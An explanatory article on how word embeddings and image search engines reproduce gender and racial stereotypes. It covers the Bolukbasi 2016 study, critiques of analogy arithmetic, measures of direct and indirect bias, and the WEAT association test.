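# Gender and racial bias in word embeddings and image search

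## What word vectors and image search engines do, and what counts as bias in them

Word embeddings and image search engines are biased when they reproduce gender or racial stereotypes from the text and pictures that people publish. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, which other programs use to represent the word's meaning. An image search engine takes a typed phrase and returns a ranked page of pictures. Stereotypes can appear in both without any rule about women, men or race. In one widely used embedding, the numbers for *nurse* are closer to those for *woman* than to those for *man*, and image searches for occupations have returned pages showing a more uneven mix of people than the occupations themselves have.

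Two papers from the mid-2010s did much to start this research. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's pictures of workers with US employment figures. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) measured gender stereotypes in word vectors learned from news articles and proposed a way to remove them.

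### How a word becomes a list of numbers

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings keep similar company: *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both turn up near *eye* and *examined*. The simplest embedding just counts that company. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use Wikipedia to show how often some words occur near others. A corner of the table looks like this:

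| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, which here means an ordered list of numbers. To compare two rows, programs usually compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both words have large numbers in the same columns. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors stops frequent words from looking similar to everything. The answer is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For *digital* and *information* it is 0.996, and for *cherry* and *information* it is 0.018.

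Count vectors are unwieldy because they have an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the entries are zero. The embeddings in most of the bias research are much shorter, often 300 numbers a word, and no single number has a clear meaning. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the designs behind word2vec, the best-known program for making such embeddings. With these designs, learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

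In word2vec's skip-gram design, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, every word starts with random numbers. The program then works through the text. On reaching *apricot* in "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes *jam* as a true neighbour and draws a few words at random, say *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, as false ones. It estimates the probability that a word *c* is a true neighbour of *w* as

$$\sigma(c\cdot w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

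and shifts the numbers slightly, so that *apricot* and *jam* get a larger dot product and *apricot* and *Tolstoy* a smaller one. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour.) After a great many of these shifts the predictions go in the bin and the vectors are the product. Nobody labels anything along the way. The step that moves *apricot* towards *jam* also moves an occupation towards whatever pronouns, names and activities surround it.

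A word's vector depends on all the contexts the word appears in and on how far other words share them, not only on which words appear next to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. Counting only adjacent words would therefore associate nursing with men, but the vector for *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*.

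Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, went back to the full table of counts. Their example is *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* about a twelfth as likely, while for *water* and *fashion*, which do not tell the two apart, the ratio is close to 1. So the ratios carry the information. GloVe looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

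$$w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j=\log X_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i* and the *b* terms are adjustable constants. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so a ratio in the text becomes a difference between two vectors.

### Man is to king as woman is to what?

Those differences are what make the famous analogies work. To answer "man is to king as woman is to ?", a program subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, adds the vector for *woman*, and looks for the word nearest the result:

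$$\arg\max_x\ \cos(x,\ \text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman})$$

Given the analogy "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", a program using word vectors finds *queen*, because the step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*. Bolukbasi and colleagues later combined ten such steps into a single gender direction.

The arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the standard software will not return any of the three words in the question. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) lifted that restriction on the widely used Google News vectors, and accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions fell from 74% to 21%. In most cases the nearest word was the second word in the question, so that man is to king as woman is to king. For "he is to doctor as she is to ?", the program returns *nurse* with the restriction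 and *doctor* without it. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that an embedding cannot fairly be faulted for failing to return *doctor* when the code ruled it out. The answer *nurse* is still some evidence of a stereotype, because it is the nearest of the remaining words.

### Contextual vectors, pictures and search

Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, which give each word one vector, so *mouse* the rodent and *mouse* the computer device share it. Language models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings, with a new vector for a word in every sentence it appears in. A researcher therefore has no single vector for *nurse* to inspect, and any measurement depends partly on the sentences chosen for the test.

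An image search engine ranks pictures that other people have already published by their relevance to a query, which is often only a word or two. Audits examine the top results (Kay and colleagues took the first 100 for each occupation), and users rely on them too, since people tend to read a high position as a sign of quality. One way to score relevance is with a joint image-text embedding, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. Developers train it on pictures paired with text so that a picture lands near its own description, and the engine can then rank pictures by their cosine similarity to the query. As in word vectors, a stereotype in such a system can take the form of unequal distances, here between a word and photographs of different groups of people.

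### Four things that people call bias

People who call a page of results or a word vector biased may mean different things, and one can easily be true without the others. They may mean that groups do not appear in equal shares, or that the shares differ from those in the actual workforce. They may also mean that a learned association matches a stereotype, whatever the workforce looks like, or that a program treats people unequally when someone uses it.

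A group is under-represented when its share of the results falls below its share in the baseline, which is whatever distribution the auditor has picked as the standard. Suppose, for round numbers, that nine in ten nurses are women, and that a search for *nurse* returns 100 pictures, 90 of them of women. The page matches the workforce exactly but has 40 fewer men than equal shares would require. A page with 50 men would meet the equal-shares standard but over-represent men relative to the workforce. A page with 98 women would match neither baseline, and it would show what Kay and colleagues call stereotype exaggeration, in which the majority in the occupation becomes a still larger majority in the pictures.

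Bolukbasi and colleagues object to the vector for *nurse* being closer to *woman* than to *man*. They accept that it is close to *woman*, since it is fairly close to *man* too and all three words are about humans. They also accept unequal distances for *brother*, because being male is part of the definition, but being female is not part of the definition of a nurse. By their standard, the difference for *nurse* is therefore a bias even if it exactly matches the share of nurses who are women. This is an equal-shares standard applied to distances between vectors. A paper on word vectors and a paper on image search can therefore agree on all the facts about nurses and still disagree about whether a result is biased.

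Whether a gender association in a word vector leads to anyone being treated worse depends on how a program uses it. Male nurses are not harmed by a program that uses the vector to work out that *nurse* and *hospital* are related, but they are treated worse by a program that sorts CVs and ranks those with female names higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example from web search, in which a search engine has to rank 127 nearly identical directory pages for computer science students. If its embedding puts computing terms nearer to male names, it would rank John's page above Mary's.

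Counting the men and women in image results also misses how they are portrayed. Kay and colleagues found that the women in their results for *construction worker* tended to be sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction. Such results could be objectionable even if the share of women matched the workforce exactly.

An auditor who uses the workforce as a baseline must still choose which country's data to use and which genders to count. Kay and colleagues used data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers one country and records only men and women, but the query *nurse* doesn't specify a country. Choosing a baseline for race is harder. When only two genders are counted, equal shares means half each, but there is no agreed number of racial groups to divide a page of results among, and population shares differ from place to place. An auditor could also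 compare the results with the pictures available on the web, which would isolate the bias the engine adds but leave out any bias already in those pictures.

### Harms, and a word left undefined

Researchers often divide the harms into two kinds. An allocative harm (many papers write "allocational") occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. The CV sorter causes allocative harm, and the construction-worker pictures cause representational harm. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) further divides representational bias into denigration, stereotyping, poor recognition and under-representation. One of its examples of stereotyping is a translation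 program that translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back, and swapped the pronouns.

The distinction between allocation bias and representation bias is not always clear. Sun and colleagues say that allocation bias appears when a model performs better on data from the majority gender, but they classify speech recognition that works better for men's voices as representation bias.

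Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, argue that confusion of this sort is common throughout the field. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and recorded the harm each paper cited as its motivation and the harm its method addressed. Thirty papers cited allocative harms, but four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Another 23 gave a vague motivation or none, and about a third had no apparent ethical motivation, often focusing on system performance instead. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite some later injustice, typically in hiring, without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues illustrate this with quotations, including a sentence from the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

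Researchers have used "racial bias" to describe word vectors that put African American names nearer to unpleasant words, programs that rate the strength of emotion in a sentence differently depending on the name in it, and filters that score tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filters are unfair to the people who write the tweets. In the other two cases, the problem is how a text represents the people it mentions. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their survey ends in May 2020 and doesn't cover image search, but the nurse example suggests the request is just as reasonable there.

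### Whether a mirror can be at fault

Some people hold that a system that matches the world needs no correction. Bolukbasi and colleagues present and then respond to the argument that word vectors reflect bias in society, so people should debias society rather than the vectors. They also grant that the association between *computer programmer* and *he* could be a useful statistic in some applications. A defender of image search can add that pictures that don't match the workforce would misinform people about it. Kay and colleagues note that a search engine that faithfully indexes biased material will return biased results even if its designers aren't prejudiced and its algorithm adds no bias.

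Others answer that a system used by millions is also part of the society it reflects. Kay and colleagues draw on cultivation theory, the idea from television research that what viewers see over the years shapes what they take to be normal. On that view, a page of image results influences the occupation it depicts. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms are harmful in their own right, even if no one loses a job over them, and a demeaning picture is still demeaning when it is typical.

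Some of this disagreement is about whether the systems accurately reflect the world. News articles, for example, are not a representative record of who does which job. Jurafsky and Martin, summarising several studies, report that gendered words become more gendered in embeddings than they were in the underlying text, and that the biases exceed those in employment statistics. Where that is so, the biases can't be defended as accurate. Where a system does match the statistics, people can still disagree about whether someone who searches for *nurse* wants results that represent the profession or just an example of a nurse, and about whether a true average about a group should ever count for or against one of its members.

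Kay and colleagues write that a search engine could keep or exaggerate the stereotype, match the gender ratio in the workforce, or balance the genders, but they decline to choose among these options. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend erring "on the side of neutrality" because of the risk of amplification.

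## How the 2016 study found gender stereotypes in word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues downloaded an existing set of word2vec vectors learned from Google News and looked for stereotypes in it. The set represents each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. One might have hoped to find few stereotypes, since many news writers are professional journalists.

Before measuring anything, the researchers took the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, with no digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They also scaled every vector to a length of one, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.

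They then hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge which associations are stereotypes. Ten workers judged each item. The researchers asked about stereotypes in the workers' culture rather than their own opinions, because people agree more about the former and may be more comfortable discussing them. A high rating therefore means that Americans recognise an association as a stereotype, but it does not measure how many women do the job.

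### Occupations between *she* and *he*

The simplest measurement needs only two gendered words. Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a direction, and the projection of an occupation *w* onto that direction is

$$w\cdot\frac{\text{she}-\text{he}}{\|\text{she}-\text{he}\|}$$

The score is positive when the occupation leans towards *she* and negative when it leans towards *he*. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose these two words because they are frequent and have few other meanings, whereas *man* can also mean mankind. They left out occupations such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling indicates gender. The five words furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*. The five furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*. These are less obvious stereotypes, and *skipper* and *captain* presumably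 appear partly because of sports coverage.

They compared these positions with the crowd's ratings using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of two lists and is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.51, a real but loose relationship, so many occupations must be well away from where the raters would have put them. When they repeated the projection with GloVe vectors learned from text collected across the web, the correlation between the two embeddings was much higher, at 0.81, so the leanings are not peculiar to word2vec or Google News.

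### A program that proposes its own analogies

An analogy puzzle normally supplies three words and asks for the fourth, which lets the person asking choose a loaded question. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a generator that needs only *she* and *he*. It goes through pairs of words (*x*, *y*) and scores how well each would complete "she is to *x* as he is to *y*":

$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\ x-y) & \text{if } \|x-y\|\le 1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

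The cosine is high when the step from *y* to *x* points in nearly the same direction as the step from *he* to *she*. The condition on distance keeps the two words close enough in meaning to be worth comparing. Without it, when the seeds are *he* and *she*, the best partner for nearly any word would be *her*, because *her* is much more feminine than a typical word.

For vectors of length one, distance and cosine are tied together by

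$$\|x-y\|^2=2-2\cos(x,y)$$

so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5. That is a demanding threshold. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, drew 100,000 random pairs of words from the same Google News vectors and found an average cosine of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

Ten crowd workers judged the generator's 150 best pairs. Five or more of them called 72 pairs appropriate, including *queen* and *king*, *waitress* and *waiter*, and *ovarian cancer* and *prostate cancer*. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that five or more workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, or 19%. But in the votes printed in their appendix, 38 pairs have at least five stereotype votes and 29 have at least six. All ten workers saw a stereotype in *midwife* and *doctor*, and nine did in *sewing* and *carpentry*.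 A few pairs, such as *hairdresser* and *barber*, counted as both appropriate and stereotyped.

The generator lists the most gender-like pairs first, so the 19% describes the top of a ranking, not the vocabulary in general. The instructions to the raters also gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, which probably encouraged them to mark the pairs *nurse* and *surgeon*, and *registered nurse* and *physician*, as stereotypes.

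Earlier in 2016, the five researchers had tried a longer list, the top 1,000 analogies, in a workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). Ten workers judged each pair, calling it stereotyped about 21% of the time and nonsense 32% of the time. For 505 of the pairs, none of the ten saw a stereotype. The pairs that all ten considered stereotyped included *surgeon* and *nurse*, as expected, but also the shops Home Depot and JC Penney.

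### From ten pairs of words to one gender direction

A single pair of gendered words is unreliable because the words can have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation, as in "oh man!", and "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *herself–himself*, *mother–father*, *daughter–son*, *Mary–John*, *woman–man*, *girl–boy*, *gal–guy* and *female–male*.

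First the researchers checked that each pair tracks what people mean by gender. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words stereotypically associated with men or women, such as *football* and *sewing*. From each collection they kept the 50 words suggested most often for each gender. They then guessed each word's gender by checking which member of a pair it was closer to. With *she* and *he*, they guessed correctly for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The lowest accuracy for any pair was 75%, for *Mary–John* on definitions and *female–male* on stereotypes. The similar figures for *she–he* are perhaps the paper's most direct evidence that the vectors are about as good a guide to gender stereotypes as to gender itself, at least for the words people think of first.

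If every pair differed only in gender, the ten differences would all point the same way. They don't, so the researchers combined them with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that accounts for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the two words of pair *i*, scaled to length one. The gender direction *g* is then

$$g=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(u\cdot d_i)^2$$

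It is the direction along which the squared lengths of the ten differences have the largest sum. Because the lengths are squared, it doesn't matter whether one subtracts *he* from *she* or *she* from *he*. If the ten differences were unrelated, no direction would account for much more than a tenth of the total. Here one direction accounted for more than half, and the second accounted for far less. When the researchers averaged over 1,000 sets of ten random vectors, the shares declined gradually from one direction to the next.

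Zhang and colleagues later measured how closely the ten pairs agree. The cosine between the differences of any two pairs averaged 0.5, compared with an average of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09 for differences between randomly chosen words. The pairs clearly share a common direction, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so *g* leaves out much of the difference within each pair.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, object to this step for related reasons. They show that a single principal component computed from a set of word pairs does not guarantee that a word is neutral with respect to all of them; that requires every direction the pairs span. They also think it was a mistake to scale the vectors to length one, because a vector's length holds information, such as how frequent the word is.

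### Direct and indirect bias

With *g* in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding as the average lean of the words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^c$$

Here *N* is the set of neutral words and *c* sets the strictness. Each word counts in proportion to its lean when *c* = 1, while any lean counts as 1 when *c* = 0. The stricter setting might suit uses such as college admissions, where even a tiny preference would be unacceptable. The Google News vectors had a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations with *c* = 1.

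Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between occupation words and the gender direction, which they take as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The number is hard to interpret on its own. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is above chance but not enormous, and it could come from a few very stereotyped jobs or many slightly stereotyped ones. The absolute value also discards the sign, so an embedding in which every occupation leaned male would score the same as one in which half leaned female by the same amount. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the measure can overstate an association, because a cosine divides out the lengths of the vectors.

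Gender can also affect how two neutral words relate to each other, which the formula for direct bias misses. *Receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*. Nothing about answering telephones explains that, but both *receptionist* and *softball* lean female. To estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each vector into a part along the gender direction and a remainder, $w=w_g+w_\perp$, and compare the similarity before and after throwing the gender part away:

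$$\beta(w,v)=1-\frac{\cos(w_\perp,\,v_\perp)}{\cos(w,\,v)}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose two words have a similarity of 0.15 and each has a component of 0.3 along *g*. The gender parts contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which leaves 0.06. Rescaling the remaining vectors to length one raises that to about 0.066. So β is 1 − 0.066 / 0.15, or 56%, which means the modest gender components account for more than half of this weak similarity.

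In the real vectors, the researchers lined up all the occupations between *softball* and *football* and looked at the ends. These are some of the extreme words, with the share of their similarity to the nearer sport that β attributes to gender:

| Closer to *softball* | β | Closer to *football* | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | footballer | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 20% | businessman | 31% |
| receptionist | 67% | maestro | 42% |
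| registered nurse | 29% | | |
| waitress | 35% | | |

*Pitcher* and *footballer* are near their sports because they name people who play them, and β is close to zero for both. (It can fall below zero because of the rescaling.) *Receptionist* is near *softball* mainly because of gender. These results are sensible, but they cover only one pair of sports, and Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that there is no true value to check β against. β is also based on the assumption that *g* captures all the gender information in the vectors. Later researchers found that stereotyped words still cluster together after *g* is removed, so β probably misses part of what it is meant to measure.

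### One short test on race

Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss race in a few sentences near the end of the paper. They projected the occupations onto a line between *minorities* and *whites*. The most extreme words at the *whites* end were *parliamentarian*, *advocate*, *deputy*, *chancellor*, *legislator* and *lawyer*. Those at the *minorities* end were *butler*, *footballer*, *socialite* and *crooner*.

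Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a strong racial stereotype, and the lists do look like one. But they did not have crowd workers rate the lists, and they calculated no correlation. *Minorities* and *whites* are also not a matched pair like *she* and *he*, since *minorities* can refer to religious or linguistic groups, or to votes in a parliament. Their workshop paper gives another racial example, in which the nearest entry to *black male* was *assaulted* and the nearest to *white male* was *entitled to*. This result is unpleasant, but it covers only one neighbour for each of two phrases. They leave measuring racial bias to future work.

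### Testing the analogy in the title

Nissim and colleagues point out that the analogy that made the paper famous, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", came from the standard solver, which also gives *queen* for *king*. The paper's own generator could not have produced it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News vectors, and *computer programmer* ranks 57,255th.

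Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the standard solver is not allowed to return a word from the question. They write that it often returns a close relative of *x*, the input word, instead, and that it can produce two opposite analogies, "he is to *x* as she is to *y*" and "he is to *y* as she is to *x*". This was one of their reasons for writing a different program, though their paper's title still uses one of the standard solver's answers.

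Nissim and colleagues found that without that restriction, the solver completes the analogy in the title with *computer programmer*, just as it completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with *doctor*. They also ask what would count as an unbiased answer when the restriction applies, since *king* has a female counterpart and *doctor* has none.

It would be wrong to conclude from the unrestricted answers that the vectors are unbiased, however, and the arithmetic shows why. With vectors of length one, the solver picks the word *y* that has the largest value of

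$$y\cdot x+(y\cdot\text{woman}-y\cdot\text{man})$$

The first term is the similarity of *y* to *x*, and the bracket is how far *y* leans towards *woman*. The word *x* scores 1 on the first term. Zhang and colleagues give the similarity of *homemaker* to *computer programmer* as 0.50, so to outscore *computer programmer* when no words are excluded, *homemaker* would need to lean towards *woman* by 0.50 more than *computer programmer* does. The vectors for *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, which puts them 0.68 apart, and the bracket cannot exceed that distance. Hardly any word could make up the difference, so the unrestricted solver will return *x* for almost any occupation, stereotyped or not, just as it returns *king* for *king*.

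Zhang and colleagues explain *homemaker* differently. *Man* and *woman* are each other's nearest neighbours in the embedding. The closer two such words are, the less subtracting one and adding the other moves the vector for *x* in "man is to *x* as woman is to ?", and in the limit the solver returns a neighbour of *x*. They support this with questions unrelated to gender. "Man is to apple as woman is to ?" gives *apples*. On 550 pairs of words with no gender relationship, the solver returned the expected partner 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when the partner was a plural. On this account, *homemaker* came up because its vector happens to be near that of *computer programmer*. Since neither term is common, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this nearness is noise.

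This explains *apples* better than *homemaker*. A step of 0.68 is not small when every vector has a length of one, and for similarity alone to explain the answer, *homemaker* would have to be the nearest neighbour of *computer programmer*, which they do not show. If gender played no part, swapping *man* and *woman* in the question should leave the answer the same, but Nissim and colleagues report that for *doctor* it changes. *Homemaker* is also the occupation furthest towards *she* on the 2016 list, so the bracket must have helped it. Similarity and the bracket probably both contributed. In that case the analogy is weak evidence of a stereotype and adds little to the plain projection of *homemaker* onto *she* and *he*.

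The generator avoids some of these problems because nobody has to choose an occupation for it. Zhang and colleagues also criticise it for returning pairs of similar words and little else, but they describe the condition as a distance of exactly 1, when it is at most 1. Similarity only determines which pairs are eligible. The generator then ranks them by how closely the difference between their vectors parallels the difference between *she* and *he*. A program that only found similar words would not have filled nearly half of its list with pairs like *niece* and *nephew*.

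Its settings are a more serious weakness. Nissim and colleagues used the generator's formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" while varying the distance limit and the number of words allowed:

| Words allowed | Limit 0.8 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| all | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

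The 2016 settings are in the middle of the table. *Midwife* alone would suggest that the embedding is stereotyped, while *doctors* alone would not. *Gynecologist* is hard to classify, since it may appear because gynecologists treat women. When applied to the whole vocabulary, the same formula completes the programmer analogy with *schoolteacher*.

People also choose which analogies to print, so a determined reader of the output could find support for nearly any claim. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias, whose first version reported that black is to criminal as caucasian is to police. Manzini and colleagues had entered the query the wrong way round, and their actual result was that caucasian is to criminal as black is to police. They corrected the error in later versions and changed the examples. When Nissim and colleagues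 tried to reproduce the new examples, they found that one reported word, *warzone*, was on average the 7,172nd answer on the list.

### Evidence that does not need analogies

These problems don't affect several of the 2016 findings, because those findings don't depend on an analogy solver or on excluding words from its answers. The unaffected findings are the ranking of occupations between *she* and *he*, the correlations of that ranking with crowdworkers' ratings and with the GloVe ranking, the sorting of stereotypical words by gender, and the direct bias of 0.08. Each was calculated using dot products or by comparing two distances.

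The scores depend on the choice of gendered words. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 occupations with each of the ten word pairs separately, and only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten. By one measure, *surgeon* leaned male with *she–he* and female with *woman–man*. Changing the word's form could also reverse the result. With *she–he*, *surgeon* leaned male but *surgeons* leaned female. The scores also did poorly on personality traits that psychologists have long used as examples of gender stereotypes, such as *assertive* for men and *compassionate* for women. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the projection onto *she–he* agreed with the stereotypes at 0.35, and the projection onto *woman–man* at 0.07.

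These results are a good reason to distrust the score of any single word, especially one near zero, where a small change can flip the sign. They are weaker evidence against the gender direction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues built from ten word pairs because single pairs are noisy, and which Zhang and colleagues did not test. A rank correlation over hundreds of occupations may also barely change even if many scores flip sign. Zhang and colleagues say they are not arguing that embeddings are free of bias.

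There is also evidence from outside the 2016 paper that compares vectors with the text behind them. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and measured each word's lean as its dot product with the *woman–man* direction and the other nine, without scaling the word to length one. They prove that if the vectors reproduced the word counts perfectly, this lean would be a multiple of

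$$\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{man})}{p(w\mid\text{woman})}$$

where $p(w\mid\text{man})$ is the probability of finding *w* near *man*. So they could calculate what the lean should be from the counts alone and compare it with the lean in the vectors. Negative numbers are female. *Nurse* went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, and *housekeeper* from −0.132 to −0.927. Over 68 stereotyped words the average lean, ignoring its sign, rose from 0.253 to 0.450. For 200 words picked at random it barely moved, from 0.125 to 0.119.

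The stereotyped words came from the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published. Because these words already stood out in another embedding, the increase probably looks larger than it would for a fresh list. The female lean of *nurse* in the text doesn't have this problem, because it comes from counting. But the same counts don't fit the most familiar example, *doctor*, which leaned slightly female on Wikipedia (−0.135) and was still slightly female in the vectors (−0.059).

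## Tests of gender and racial association, and where the associations come from

Scores for single words are noisy, so researchers also compare whole groups of words. The standard method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). They circulated a first draft in August 2016, at about the same time as the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

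WEAT is based on a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. If they are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

### How the test works

The test needs four lists of words. Two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, name the things to compare, such as mathematics and the arts. Two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, name what they might be associated with, such as men and women. Each target word *w* gets an association score:

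$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The score is positive if *w* is closer, on average, to the words in *A*. If *A* contained only *she* and *B* only *he*, this would be the 2016 projection measure up to a constant. The effect size then compares the two target lists:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

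Here is a tiny case with invented numbers:

| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| math | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| algebra | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| dance | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

The mathematics words average 0.08 and the arts words −0.08, a gap of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.095, so *d* is 0.16 / 0.095, or about 1.68.

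A permutation test then checks whether randomly regrouping the same words would give as large a gap. Four words can be divided into a first and a second pair in six ways, and only the original division gives a gap as large as 0.16. A one-in-six chance is weak evidence. Two lists of eight words each allow 12,870 divisions, so a small *p*-value is possible. (Caliskan and colleagues describe this step as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words.) The *p*-value applies only to the words on the lists, and a different choice of mathematics words might give another result.

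The effect size is easy to misread too, because people often judge it by the conventions for a statistic called Cohen's *d*, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between the group means by the spread within each group and has no upper limit, whereas WEAT divides it by the spread across both groups together. That spread includes the gap between the groups, so WEAT's effect size can never exceed 2, or 1.94 with two lists of eight. It also doesn't depend on scale, so if every score in the table were a tenth as large, it would still be 1.68. A large effect size means that the two lists barely overlap, which can happen even when all the differences in cosine are small.

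### Gender and race in text from the web

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors that the makers of GloVe had learned from 840 billion words of web pages. They took most of their word lists from earlier IAT studies, which allowed them to check whether the vectors showed the associations that psychologists had found in people. These are the gender results, with eight words in every list:

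| Target lists | Attribute lists | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The WEAT and IAT results point in the same direction, with men more closely associated with careers, mathematics and science. The effect sizes can't be compared across the columns, because the "subjects" are words in a WEAT and people in an IAT. The effect size of 1.81 for names and careers is close to the maximum, so almost every male name on the list scored higher than almost every female one. The science list contains *Einstein*, which may have pulled the science words towards *he* for reasons that have little to do with science in general.

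Caliskan and colleagues tested racial associations with first names, some of which are much more common in one group than in another. The words *black* and *white* are also colours, so their vectors mix several meanings. One test compared 32 names typical of European Americans and 32 typical of African Americans with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Two more tests used 16 names per group, and one of these also used shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The European American names were closer to the pleasant words. The researchers repeated all their tests with word2vec vectors from Google News and again report significant results and large effects.

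The WEAT researchers also connect the race results to a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan on which job applicants employers invite to interview, and write that biases in language can replicate that kind of prejudiced decision. That claim is too strong, because their study did not test hiring decisions. It found an association in the vectors that might contribute to such a decision.

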